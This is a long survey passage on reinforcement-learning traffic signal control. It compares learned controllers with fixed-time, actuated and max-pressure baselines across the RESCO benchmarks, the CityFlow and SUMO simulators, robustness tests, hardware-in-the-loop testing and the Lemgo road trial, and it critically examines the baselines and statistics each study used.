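Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight did poorly because its junctions share one neural network despite differing so much in layout. This fits the Cologne results, where MPLight was close to IDQN at the single junction but far behind on the corridor. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because the basic version of MPLight also failed to converge at the single Ingolstadt junction, where no other junction uses the network. An extended version that also receives IDQN's inputs did converge there, and the table shows its score. The extra inputs did not help on most of the other road networks, so missing inputs don't fully explain the poor results either.

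Training settings may affect the results as much as algorithm design does. Ault and Sharon kept each algorithm's settings the same on every network, and they used IDQN's settings for MPLight. MPLight might do much better if it were tuned for Cologne. A coding error is a less likely explanation for its results, because on a synthetic grid their version of MPLight improved on max pressure by 11%, close to the 13% its developers reported.

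The ranking reversed on a second synthetic grid, with busy streets in one direction and quiet ones in the other, where FMA2C beat IDQN by 44%. The two algorithms had different sensing assumptions, which may explain some of the difference. Coordination may also help more on a tight grid than among the scattered, irregular signals of a German city. Ault and Sharon did not test these explanations separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

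### Simple rules on the same networks

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, reran the four learned controllers on RESCO's corridors and regions and published the baselines' scores beside theirs. They averaged each learned controller's results over its best stretch of consecutive training episodes, ten for IDQN and MPLight and a hundred for the other two. This is stricter than using the single best episode, but still generous. The table gives average travel times, in seconds, for the runs without incidents.

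| Controller | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt corridor | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 141 | 167 | 126 | 327 |
| Fixed-time | 76 | 115 | 117 | 295 |
| Max pressure | 129 | 92 | 80 | 551 |
| Greedy | 135 | 85 | 101 | 302 |
| IDQN | 92 | 86 | 72 | 243 |
| MPLight | 111 | 99 | 79 | 285 |
| IPPO | 115 | 111 | 104 | 310 |
| FMA2C | 88 | 98 | 87 | 253 |

(The published table labels two Ingolstadt corridor rows "greedy". The assignment here follows the row order for the other networks and a figure in the text.)

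IDQN was the best learned controller on three of the four networks, but it beat every baseline only in Ingolstadt. Its travel time was 18% shorter than the fixed-time plan's in the Ingolstadt region and 9% shorter than max pressure's on the Ingolstadt corridor. In the Cologne region, the greedy rule did slightly better than IDQN. On the Cologne corridor, the fixed-time plan beat every other controller, with a travel time 14% shorter than FMA2C's. When Nguyen and colleagues blocked lanes at two random places in each episode, each network's best controller stayed the same.

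They also froze the policies from the best part of training and tested them, again without incidents. IDQN's travel time stayed within 4% of its training score on three of these networks, and on the Cologne corridor it was 18% shorter. MPLight's was 66% longer on the Cologne corridor and 63% longer in the Ingolstadt region. FMA2C's was 60% longer in the Cologne region. An agency would install a frozen policy like these, so the best training scores are a poor guide to how MPLight and FMA2C would perform in use. Training with incidents didn't reliably prepare the controllers for them, possibly because the policies overfitted to the particular blockages in their training.

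### The same controllers in two simulators

The ranking of the algorithms depends on the simulator, even on the same network. Mei, Lei and colleagues (2023) built *Libsignal*, a library that converts road networks and traffic between CityFlow and SUMO so that the same controller can train in both. They adjusted the simulators to agree as closely as possible, for example by stopping SUMO's drivers from changing route. The table gives average travel time in seconds for some of their controllers on a synthetic grid of 16 junctions and on RESCO's Cologne junction and corridor.

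| Controller | Grid, CityFlow | Grid, SUMO | Junction, CityFlow | Junction, SUMO | Corridor, CityFlow | Corridor, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 161 | 154 | 63 | 55 | 54 | 74 |
| IDQN | 143 | 149 | 58 | 62 | 50 | 81 |
| PressLight | 150 | 153 | 58 | 62 | 49 | 71 |
| MPLight | 139 | 147 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 92 |
| IPPO | 545 | 238 | 51 | 58 | 50 | 78 |

On the grid, these five controllers rank in the same order in both simulators, although MPLight's advantage over max pressure shrinks from 13% in CityFlow to 5% in SUMO. At the Cologne junction, max pressure ranks last of the five in CityFlow but first in SUMO.

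Mei and colleagues list several differences between CityFlow and SUMO that remained after calibration. CityFlow has no pedestrian signals, and its vehicles generally keep to the lanes that their routes require. SUMO's drivers change lanes according to conditions and sometimes slow down at random as they approach a signal. These differences matter more at an irregular junction than on a uniform grid. They could also help explain why learned controllers have tended to look so good in CityFlow, though two Cologne networks are not much evidence for that.

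The performance of the fixed-time baseline also depends on its green times and the simulator. On the Cologne corridor, lengthening every green in the fixed-time plan from 10 to 30 seconds cut average travel time from 502 to 99 seconds in CityFlow, but raised it from 125 to 153 seconds in SUMO. A study could therefore report a much larger or smaller gain over "fixed-time control" by choosing a different plan or simulator.

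Mei and colleagues conclude that IDQN and similar methods outperform conventional ones "all the time", but in their own results max pressure beat IDQN on both Cologne networks in SUMO. The scores also changed between versions of the work. In the workshop paper, *LibSignal* (2022), by Mei, Lei and colleagues, max pressure was the fastest controller on the Cologne corridor in SUMO at 60 seconds, while an actor-critic method called MAPG took 1,277 seconds. In the version from a year later, MAPG was the fastest at 71 seconds.

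### From one junction to 164

RESCO has two single junctions. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested whether a ranking of controllers at one junction would hold across the hundreds in a city. They described Salt Lake City's signalized junctions by six features: number of lanes, speed limit, lane length, traffic inflow, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. This gave 164 distinct junctions. An appendix mentions 345, presumably the count before junctions with the same description were merged. They ran six of RESCO's controllers on each of the 164: IDQN, IPPO, MPLight, extended MPLight, max pressure and a tuned fixed-time plan.

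Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new policy for each junction, so they were testing whether the training method works reliably, which is easier than making one policy work at every junction. They divided the average delay per vehicle by the delay under an untuned fixed-time plan and weighted each type of junction by how common it is. A score below 1 means less delay than under the untuned plan.

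At RESCO's single Ingolstadt junction, IPPO had 16% less delay than the untuned plan (a score of 0.84). Across Salt Lake City it had 70% more (1.7) and came last. The tuned fixed-time plan and max pressure both did much better than all four learned controllers. IPPO's performance had already varied between junctions in RESCO's own results, where its delay was the lowest of the four at the Ingolstadt junction but about twice IDQN's at the Cologne one.

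This is good evidence that a few hand-picked junctions can give the wrong ranking, but weaker evidence that fixed-time plans are better than learned controllers. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against drawing the second conclusion. They derived the inflows from traffic counts averaged over a year, which removes the peaks that a responsive controller could exploit. The published inflows also look odd, with a mean of 73.5 vehicles an hour and a standard deviation of 774. Those figures are possible only if some street carries more than 8,000 vehicles an hour, so it is hard to know how busy the simulated junctions were.

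Testing every junction takes a lot of computation when each needs its own training run. Jayawardana and colleagues grouped similar junctions and tested one from each group. Their scores were reasonably accurate once they tested about half of the 164 junctions. That still requires about 80 training runs per algorithm, and more if runs are repeated with different random seeds. A later release of RESCO adds more algorithms and some Salt Lake City scenarios.

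### Rankings and streets

A shared benchmark is useful mainly for ranking algorithms under stated conditions and for disproving claims that one of them is best everywhere. It is much less useful for estimating how much time drivers would save. RESCO's trips never vary, its measurements are exact, and nobody has compared its simulated delays with delays on the same streets under a learned controller.

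Researchers still use the RESCO networks. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) uses them to test rewards written by a language model, and again scores the best policy reached during training.

Many city streets widen into several turning lanes just before a junction, and these lanes can be very short. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* that a controller that counts queues only in those lanes misses every vehicle waiting further back. If it minimises the measured queue, it may then hold traffic where the detectors can't register it. This could be why max pressure did worse than random choice in the Ingolstadt region in the 2025 tests.

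Their remedy adds a count of stopped vehicles upstream of the turning lanes. Their controller uses model predictive control, not reinforcement learning. A neural network learns to predict how queues will respond to the signals, and a planner searches for the phases with the lowest predicted cost. In simulations with incidents on a grid and on the 21-junction Ingolstadt network, it had shorter average travel times than fixed-time control, max pressure and five learned controllers. On the Ingolstadt network, its travel time was 13% shorter than that of a max pressure rule with the same upstream count. A controller can lower its average travel time by letting fewer vehicles in, but here nearly as many vehicles entered the network as under the max pressure rule. Replacing the neural network with a calibrated conventional traffic model raised travel time by 31% to 34%, so the predictions mattered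 as well as the extra detectors. The controller also received the location of each incident the moment it began, but on a real street somebody would have to detect the incident first.

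## One eight-phase intersection tested on unfamiliar traffic

RESCO replays the same trips in every episode, and its baselines do not include actuated control. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, address both gaps, though only at one invented junction in SUMO. They trained controllers on some traffic patterns, tested them on others, and compared them with actuated control that they had re-optimised for each test.

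### Learning inside the ring-barrier rules

In each direction, the main road has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the side street has one through lane and a left-turn lane. No vehicles turn right, and every left turn has its own green. The policy receives 18 numbers: the vehicle count in each of the ten lanes and, for each of the eight numbered movements, how long it has been green (zero if it is red). Kwesiga and colleagues assume that connected vehicles or video cameras supply the counts.

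An action is one of the eight permitted pairs of movements. Action masking enforces minimum greens, clearance intervals and the barrier. The neural network scores every pair, and the program replaces the scores of forbidden pairs with large negative numbers before converting all the scores into probabilities, so the probability of a forbidden pair is practically zero. If movement 2 has not yet had its minimum green, for example, only 2 with 5 and 2 with 6 remain available. The time between decisions varies. The program works out when each ring could next change, and the policy chooses again at the earlier of the two times. The constraints do not include pedestrian crossing times.

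The reward is minus the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches, with each vehicle's delay divided by 300 seconds. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same method as RESCO's IPPO. Its critic network estimates the value V of each state, from which the program calculates an action's advantage, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s), or how much better the outcome was than expected. Let ρ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training then maximises

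min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old policy chose a pair of movements with a probability of 30%, and the outcome was better than expected. Raising the probability to 36% improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra benefit, so a single lucky outcome cannot change the policy much.

### Familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Each traffic pattern specifies how many vehicles per hour travel from each approach to each exit. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C, and kept D, E and F for testing. They used an index developed for comparing images to measure how much the patterns differ. On the scale below, 0 means identical patterns.

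| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 |

On pattern A, both policies reduced average delay for all eight movements, by 11.1% to 31.7% compared with actuated control. Delay fell least for through traffic on the main road, by 11% to 14%, and fell by 28% to 32% for through traffic on the side street. Kwesiga and colleagues give no figure for the whole junction. The unweighted average reduction across the eight movements is about 23% or 24%, but the typical driver's delay probably fell by less, since the main road's through lanes are likely to be the busiest.

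These percentages all come from a pattern that both policies had trained on. For the unfamiliar patterns, the published results are charts and descriptions. On pattern D, the single-pattern policy caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound through and left-turning traffic, where demand had changed most. The three-pattern policy beat actuated control on most movements, but not on the northbound and southbound left turns, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour each. Movements this light contribute little to total delay, so training does little to reduce their delays. On pattern E, which resembles A, both policies beat actuated control on most movements but not on westbound through traffic. On pattern F, the three-pattern policy did much better than the single-pattern one on the busy movements and slightly worse on the two quiet left turns.

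Varied training therefore helped, and its drawbacks were small. The reward levelled off after about 1,250 simulated hours instead of 500, and the three-pattern policy performed almost as well on pattern A as the single-pattern policy. But the three-pattern policy also had an easier test, because it never faced traffic as unfamiliar as D was to the single-pattern policy. Pattern D is 0.349 away from B, which is closer than F is to A. The ten simulation runs for each test repeat the traffic but not the training, so they don't show whether training again would produce an equally good policy.

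All the patterns load the junction to between 50% and 105% of its capacity. Kwesiga and colleagues chose this range because minimum green times largely determine the signal timing in lighter traffic, while in heavier traffic most greens run to their maximum under any controller. The range is sensible for finding differences, but it covers the conditions in which a responsive controller can help most.

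Few studies test policies on demand very different from their training traffic, as *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) also points out. Taschin and Tonguz (2025) did so in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, using 20 generated patterns of 4,000 vehicles at one simulated junction. For each pattern, they prepared an actuated controller and a learned one that used a variant of the FRAP design found in MPLight. They then ran every controller on all 20 patterns. They treated two patterns as far apart if many of their five-minute vehicle counts differed substantially.

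Travel time rose with distance under both kinds of control. Distance predicted travel time better for the learned controllers, and Taschin and Tonguz suggest that this is because learned controllers deteriorate more sharply on unfamiliar traffic. That may be true, but the better prediction shows only that the results lie closer to a straight line, which could be no steeper than the line for actuated control.

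In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) estimated which mixtures of demand trained controllers handled worst, then trained the controllers further on those mixtures. On a simulated grid of nine junctions based on central Athens, the extra training shortened queues by up to 51% in the worst cases. The baseline was the same controllers without the extra training, so the figure does not show how the retrained controllers would compare with actuated control.

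### What the gain is measured against

Kwesiga and colleagues set a demanding baseline. They gave every movement a detector and optimised the actuated timings for each test pattern in Synchro, a commercial signal-timing program, though a city would rarely retime its signals so promptly when traffic changes. On patterns D, E and F, the actuated controller therefore had settings made for traffic that the learned controllers had not been trained on.

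However, the learned controllers received exact vehicle counts for every lane, while actuated control responds to calls from detectors. Kwesiga and colleagues did not test max pressure or another rule with the same counts, so some of the 11% to 32% improvement may come from better sensing.

An experiment with data from Suzhou, China, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It used deep Q-learning to set green splits from number-plate cameras, which give only partial information about the traffic. The learned controller performed 22% better than a time-of-day plan from Synchro but only 3.9% better than SCOOT. If both percentages use the same delay measure and delay under the plan is set to 100, delay is 78 under the learned controller and about 81 under SCOOT. Replacing the plan with SCOOT would therefore cut delay by about 19 points, and replacing SCOOT with the learned controller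 would cut it by about 3 more.

Even that 3-point improvement is doubtful, because SCOOT's result came from a field experiment, while the learned controller's apparently came from a traffic model fitted to the camera data. A small error in that model could explain the whole difference. The researchers call the improvement marginal and attribute its small size to congestion and to the restricted inputs and outputs.

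A much larger figure comes from a simulated junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) trained a PPO policy that keeps four phases in a fixed order and sets each green to between 15 and 60 seconds. Compared with what the paper calls actuated control, the policy cut the average queue by 34.4%, from 17.4 vehicles to 11.4, and the average delay by the same percentage, from 41.5 seconds to 27.2. These are the same result, because both measures are calculated from the total time vehicles spent stationary. The average queue is that total divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day, and the average delay is the total divided by the roughly 36,200 vehicles that passed through.

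The baseline also differs from standard actuated control. It gives each phase 15 seconds of green plus 0.9 seconds for every queueing vehicle, up to 60 seconds, and does not end a green when vehicles stop arriving. Alsaqabi tuned the formula for the lowest delay, so it is a reasonable baseline, but the result does not show whether the policy would beat an existing actuated signal. The 34% is not comparable with Kwesiga and colleagues' figures, because Alsaqabi counts only time spent below 0.1 metres per second as delay, while they count all time lost compared with free-flowing traffic.

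Alsaqabi's policy kept its advantage when demand changed. Compared with the same baseline, it cut delay by 26% when traffic fell by 15%, and by 37% when traffic rose by 15%. A policy trained on weekdays cut delay by 25% on Friday and 34% on Saturday, which are weekend days in Kuwait. Scaling all traffic up or down by 15% leaves the proportions between movements unchanged, so it is an easier test than the switch from pattern A to pattern D.

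### Surges, incidents and failed sensors

Early evidence on larger disruptions comes from Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated a single junction in Aimsun, a commercial traffic simulator, with weekday morning traffic based on detector data from a real junction. Their learned controller is a deep Q-network that picks one of four phases every ten seconds. Its inputs are the longest queue in each phase and the time since that phase last had green. The reward uses the change in the squared queues. (As printed, the formula would reward growing queues, presumably a misprint, since the controller learned to shorten them.)

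The table gives travel time in seconds, averaged over ten runs. Each disruption lasted two of the four simulated hours, except the lower demand, which lasted throughout.

| Scenario | Fixed-time | Actuated | Learned | Reduction compared with actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 341 | 300 | 202 | 33% |
| Demand 30% lower | 220 | 171 | 168 | 2% |
| Traffic towards an event doubles | 380 | 304 | 238 | 22% |
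| Traffic leaving an event rises 2.5 times | 414 | 319 | 306 | 4% |
| No traffic from the east | 311 | 227 | 197 | 13% |
| Lanes from the east partly blocked | 402 | 324 | 258 | 20% |

The gain over actuated control ranged from 2% to 33% at the same junction with the same algorithm. It was largest in normal traffic, so testing only that scenario would have missed the smaller gains. The actuated controller used Aimsun's default settings, and good tuning could shrink the gains. A second learned controller, which kept the phases in order and could only lengthen or shorten one green by five seconds per cycle, did worse than actuated control in every scenario.

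For each row, Rodrigues and Azevedo had trained the learned controller on the same disruption they tested it on. Policies trained only on normal traffic performed far worse. When lanes were blocked, travel time almost tripled in extreme cases, and after the simulated event it was longer and very erratic. A policy trained on normal traffic could adapt to the event traffic within a couple of episodes of further training. But each episode simulates four hours, so the controller would have to be trained beforehand, because a disruption on a real street would be over before it had adapted.

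Rodrigues and Azevedo also made sensors fail at random, with a failed sensor reporting a queue of zero. In one test, each working sensor had a 1% chance of failing at every step and each failed sensor had a 5% chance of recovering, so about a sixth of them were not working at any time. Such a failure makes a full lane look empty, which is more dangerous than the usual detector fault under actuated control, where a permanent call still gives the traffic a green.

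Even when training included the same failures, travel time was 315 seconds, worse than actuated control with working detectors. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the neural network during training, cut travel time to 222 seconds, probably because the network could no longer depend heavily on any one input. When failures lasted ten times as long and removed all queue data for a phase, travel time was 437 seconds without dropout and 281 with it. Falsified vehicle data can also degrade learned controllers, particularly those that rely on reports from connected vehicles.

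Rodrigues and Azevedo concluded that learned controllers need to train on disruptions, but such training did not reliably help in later tests by Nguyen and colleagues. On their synthetic grid of 16 junctions, two randomly placed incidents raised IDQN's travel time from 146 to 192 seconds, even though it had trained with such incidents. The simple greedy rule's travel time rose only from 145 to 161 seconds. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 experiments, the incident always happened in the same place, so the policy could learn a response to that blockage. Nguyen and colleagues think controllers also need explicit information about an incident.

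### Testing with a real signal controller

Even a policy that performs well in unfamiliar traffic has to work with the equipment in a roadside cabinet. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real signal controller to simulated vehicles. The controller runs its own minimum greens, yellows and red clearances, and the simulator reads the lights and moves the vehicles to match. This can expose timing and communication problems that a software-only test would miss, without risk to drivers.

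Commercial controllers normally run timing plans, and earlier hardware tests uploaded such plans in advance. A learned controller instead sends a new decision every few seconds. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, built software to connect the two, which they describe as the first testbed for this kind of control. It works as follows:

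1. The algorithm chooses the next phases, or decides when to change or how long a green should last. The software converts the decision into one numbered movement for each ring and checks for conflicts.
2. The software sends the controller a call for those movements, like the call a detector would place. It uses NTCIP, a standard language for traffic equipment.
3. The controller carries out the yellow and red clearance itself. Meanwhile the software reads the lights ten times a second, passes their state to SUMO, and discards any new command until the change is complete.

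Zhang and colleagues tested the system in a laboratory with one Econolite Cobalt controller, built in 2021, and one simulated junction. The software took less than a millisecond on average to turn a decision into a command. A complete change of phase took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds, against the programmed 5 seconds. (The published conflict table is inverted and marks the eight compatible pairs as conflicts.)

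The delay added by the software is therefore negligible for traffic control. The experiment does not show whether any algorithm reduces congestion, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure traffic delays. If communication fails or a phase change takes too long, the software stops sending commands until another program or a person starts the recovery procedure. Because the software is the only source of calls in this set-up, a street installation would need a reliable way to fall back to ordinary control.

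Hardware tests also run in real time. Kwesiga and colleagues trained for 5,000 simulated hours, which would take almost seven months on one physical controller. Researchers would therefore train a policy in software and use the hardware to check the finished version.

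## Lemgo: a learned controller on a working junction

In 2022 a learned controller ran the traffic lights at a real junction in Lemgo, a town in north-western Germany. The project, KI4LSA (roughly "AI for traffic signals"), lasted 30 months and ended that August. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, the Lemgo branch of a German applied-research institute, worked on it with the signal manufacturer Stührenberg, the town's utility company, the state road agency and CAT Traffic. The institute's closing press release, *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), reports about 10% less travel time for vehicles. It also calls the test the first of its kind in the world, though a British project makes a rival claim. The researchers described their simulator and safety rules in detail, so readers can follow most of how the controller was moved from simulation to the junction.

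### The simulated junction

The team trained its controllers in LemgoRL, free software that Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. The software contains a SUMO model of one congested junction, where four streets meet and pedestrians can cross on every side. The team counted cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians there during an afternoon rush hour, from 15:00 to 16:10. The simulator uses these counts to set the probability that a road user appears each second, so traffic differs a little from run to run.

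Every second, the policy selects one of seven phases that traffic engineers designed for the real junction. An eighth phase, with every light red, is only a transition between the others. A separate safety layer, which engineers wrote in commercial signal-planning software, then checks the selection. It enforces minimum and maximum greens and carries out the yellow and clearance times. If pedestrians have just started to cross, for example, it blocks any selection that would cut their green too short.

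The reward is minus the sum, over all lanes and crossings, of queue length, the first vehicle's waiting time and the first pedestrian's waiting time. After scaling, a pedestrian's wait counts a quarter as much as a vehicle's. That weight is as much a political choice as a technical one, and Müller and colleagues suggest that a congested city could raise it to discourage driving. In *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a set of slides about the road test, Müller (2024) gives a simpler reward, minus a weighted sum of vehicle and pedestrian travel times. Either the team changed the reward for the road test or the slide simplifies it.

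The team trained the 2021 controller with PPO and tested it over 20 simulated rush hours. The first vehicle in a lane waited 38 seconds on average, against 63 under a greedy rule and 96 under fixed-time control. Pedestrians waited 2 seconds, against 8 and 16. But vehicles' average speed was 8% lower than under fixed-time control. The reward includes waiting but not speed, so the large gains are in the quantities the policy was trained to reduce. The fixed-time baseline used green times from the junction's real afternoon program, but in a rigid sequence. The real junction has detectors, so its own control may well do better than this baseline.

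### Forbidding what drivers would find odd

A safety layer makes a policy safe without teaching it the rules. When the layer overrules a request, the policy has to learn from the result of an action it did not choose. In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) replaced the layer with action masking. They wrote the engineers' rules as a graph, with phases as points and permitted changes between them as arrows. The changes available at a given second depend on which phases have run and for how long.

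They also used the mask to block behaviour that was legal but strange. When the east-west queue had cleared, the policy would turn every light red before a north-south green. This all-red phase had to last more than six seconds. If new vehicles arrived from the east or west in that time, the policy sometimes gave them green again while the north-south drivers kept waiting. This may have been the best choice for the reward, but Müller and Sabatelli thought it would cause stress, so they added hand-written rules that forbid it.

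The researchers trained each version five times, and the table gives averages for the best three runs. The penalty is minus the total reward, so lower is better.

| Version | Vehicle travel time | Longest pedestrian wait | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer, no masking | 53.1 s | 14.1 s | 749 |
| Masking for safety | 50.5 s | 18.7 s | 707 |
| Masking for safety and driver stress | 51.4 s | 14.8 s | 750 |

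The rules against odd switching raised the penalty by 6% and travel time by 2%, which seems a small sacrifice for lights that drivers can understand. Masking for safety alone shortened vehicle journeys, partly by serving pedestrians less well.

Averaging only the best three runs hides the main benefit of masking, which is reliability. Two of the five runs with the safety layer got stuck on a poor policy, while none of the ten runs with masking did. Over all five runs of each method, the average penalty is about 963 with the safety layer, 721 with masking for safety and 757 with the extra rules. One of the two stuck policies had the shortest vehicle travel time of the five trained with the safety layer, at 49.7 seconds, so a worse reward can evidently accompany a shorter travel time, even at a single junction. The 2022 experiments include no conventional controller, so they show which training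 method works better but not whether the result beats the existing signals.

### A test in a second simulator

A policy can exploit quirks of the simulator it trained in. In *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Müller and Sabatelli (2023) therefore trained policies in SUMO and tested them in VISSIM, a commercial simulator with a different model of how drivers follow one another. They also drew the VISSIM junction from satellite images, whereas the SUMO version came from OpenStreetMap.

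They tried two remedies for the sim-to-real gap. One was domain randomisation, or training across many randomly varied simulations. The other was meta-learning, which looks for a policy that can adapt quickly. Let θ be the weights of the neural network and Lᵢ its loss in simulation i. One trial update gives

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where α is the step size. Training then chooses the θ that minimises the sum of Lᵢ(θᵢ′) over all the simulations. It judges the starting weights by how well the network performs after the update, so a few hours of experience in a new setting should be enough to adjust it.

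The table gives averages over three levels of sensor error in VISSIM, with five simulated hours at each.

| Training | Queue per lane | Longest vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 13.7 m | 206 s | 3.5 s |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 m | 137 s | 3.4 s |
| Meta-learning | 9.4 m | 98 s | 4.9 s |
| Meta-learning, then five more episodes | 9.5 m | 101 s | 4.7 s |

Domain randomisation cut the longest vehicle wait by a third without making pedestrians wait longer. Meta-learning cut it by about half but increased pedestrian waits by about 40%, or 1.4 seconds. The meta-learning network also failed to learn from hour-long episodes, so Müller and Sabatelli shortened them to 30 minutes.

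On average, the extra episodes made the policy slightly worse, although they were meant to be the strength of meta-learning. Müller and Sabatelli blame the sensors. In SUMO the program can calculate the reward from exact queues, but during adaptation it has only noisy sensor measurements, and a policy trained to respond strongly to a few updates will also respond to the measurement errors. A controller that kept learning on a real street would have the same problem.

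Müller and Sabatelli are optimistic in considering a policy that succeeds in VISSIM highly likely to perform similarly on the road. VISSIM is also a simulator, and the tests kept traffic at its measured volume, in the middle of the training range. The comparison included no conventional controller, so the results again show only that some learned policies transfer better than others.

The 2023 paper also states that nobody had deployed a learned signal controller in the real world, although Müller's own institute had announced the Lemgo result the year before. The paper cites surveys from 2021 and 2022 for this claim. The claim may refer to permanent use, or it may have been out of date.

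### Equipping one junction instead of ten

The junction's existing detectors could not supply the data the policy needed, so the team mounted cameras and radar sensors on the signal masts and put a computer in a roadside cabinet. According to Müller, the team trained an existing object-recognition neural network on its own pictures to detect cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers. The set contained about 6,400 daytime images from 18 camera positions. A separate program monitored each of the four approaches and passed its counts to the policy, which sent its chosen phase to Stührenberg's signal controller.

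The mast foundations left no way to run permanent cables from the sensors to the cabinet, so the team used Wi-Fi. The 60 GHz link sometimes failed, and a 5 GHz link proved more stable. Poor visibility was also a problem, and Müller and Sabatelli's 2023 paper includes a picture from a rainy night in which the camera system missed a vehicle. A lost camera feed could make a full road look empty to the policy, as in Rodrigues and Azevedo's simulated sensor failures.

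The KI4LSA team originally planned to control a street with ten sets of signals. Jürgen Jasperneite, the institute's director, said in the press release that the initial work of upgrading the junctions made this impossible within the project period, so the team limited itself to one junction. The German transport ministry gave the project about €1.2 million. Much of that presumably paid for research that a second town would not have to repeat, but every junction would need the sensors, masts and wireless links. Simulation studies take exact vehicle counts from the simulator, and the percentages they report do not account for the cost of this equipment.

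Jasperneite also said that the savings would probably have been larger with ten junctions. That is plausible, since a controller for a whole street could time greens for approaching platoons. But the savings could also have been smaller, because neighbouring signals are harder to control together, and RESCO's coordinated methods often did worse than independent ones.

### The road result

Müller bases the 10% figure on nine comparisons, in medium and heavy traffic, between the learned controller and the junction's conventional control. Each compared periods of one to several hours that the team chose for their very similar traffic volumes. The cameras measured travel time within their field of view, and it averaged about 10% lower under the learned controller.

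Cameras near a junction miss vehicles queueing further back, so a controller could appear to save time by holding traffic out of view. To check for this, the team used Google's data on vehicle movements for 300 metres in each direction, which did not come from the sensors that fed the policy. Müller reports that travel time fell over this longer distance too, so the cameras' short range is unlikely to explain the whole saving.

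Before the road test, Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* put the simulated improvement in traffic flow at 10% to 15%. The road result is at the lower end of that range, which suggests that the sim-to-real gap was modest. But "traffic flow" may not mean travel time here, and the simulated baseline may have differed from the control on the street. In the same article, Müller expected the policy to need adjusting because the simulation was not an exact copy of reality.

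The project's figures for emissions and stops come from simulation, not road measurements. The press release gives 15% to 20% less noise and pollution, and up to 20% fewer stops per vehicle. Müller's slides give a 10% to 20% reduction in emissions compared with conventional control, calculated from a standard European handbook of emission factors. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's early project description, *Project KI4LSA*, included sensors for environmental data, so the team had at least hoped to measure conditions on site.

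### How much nine comparisons can show

The average of 10% is a credible sign that the controller worked. A policy trained in simulation ran a real junction for hours at a time, and traffic apparently moved somewhat faster. The size of the improvement and the reason for it are much less certain.

Comparing periods with similar traffic volume is better than comparing any two afternoons, but the periods can still differ in left turns, lorries, pedestrians or weather. The researchers could also have introduced bias unintentionally if they chose the periods after seeing travel times. Müller does not say in the slides whether they fixed the periods beforehand.

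Matching by volume has a subtler problem in heavy traffic, because the number of vehicles that get through depends partly on the controller. Suppose conventional control can pass 1,500 vehicles an hour and the learned controller 1,600. In an hour when conventional control passes 1,500, perhaps 1,600 drivers wanted to get through and the queue kept growing. Matching that hour with one in which the learned controller also passed 1,500 exaggerates the learned controller's advantage in travel time, because demand was lower and it had capacity to spare. This would matter only if the junction was close to full and the team matched vehicles served instead of vehicles arriving.

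Neither the press release nor the slides give a margin of error for the 10%. Müller's doctoral thesis (2025), *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning*, treats Lemgo as the first of three case studies. Its abstract mentions the simulator, the safety layer and the methods for bridging the gap between simulation and reality, but no measurements from the road.

How far the average can be trusted depends on how much the nine reductions vary. Suppose the comparisons were independent and the reductions had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, with a typical result falling anywhere from no gain to 20%. A 95% confidence interval around the average would then run from roughly 2% to 18%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would include zero. With 5 points, it would run from about 6% to 14%, and the result would be fairly solid. Publishing the nine numbers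 would let readers see which case applies.

The baseline is also vague. Müller calls it "conventional" control, which could mean a recently tuned actuated program or one that nobody had revised for years. The learned controller also had new cameras and radar, so the 10% measures the combined effect of the controller and the sensors. A well-tuned rule using the same sensors might have achieved some or all of it. More comparisons at this junction would not show how the method performs elsewhere, as the Salt Lake City simulations showed.

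### The switchback test

A better way is to choose the periods at random. In a switchback test, researchers divide the calendar into periods, randomly assign each one to the new system or the old, and compare average results under the two. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the method to studies that alternated the diets of dairy cows. Ride-hailing companies now use it to test prices and dispatching rules, which affect a whole city at once. The method also suits a junction, because two controllers cannot run it at the same time.

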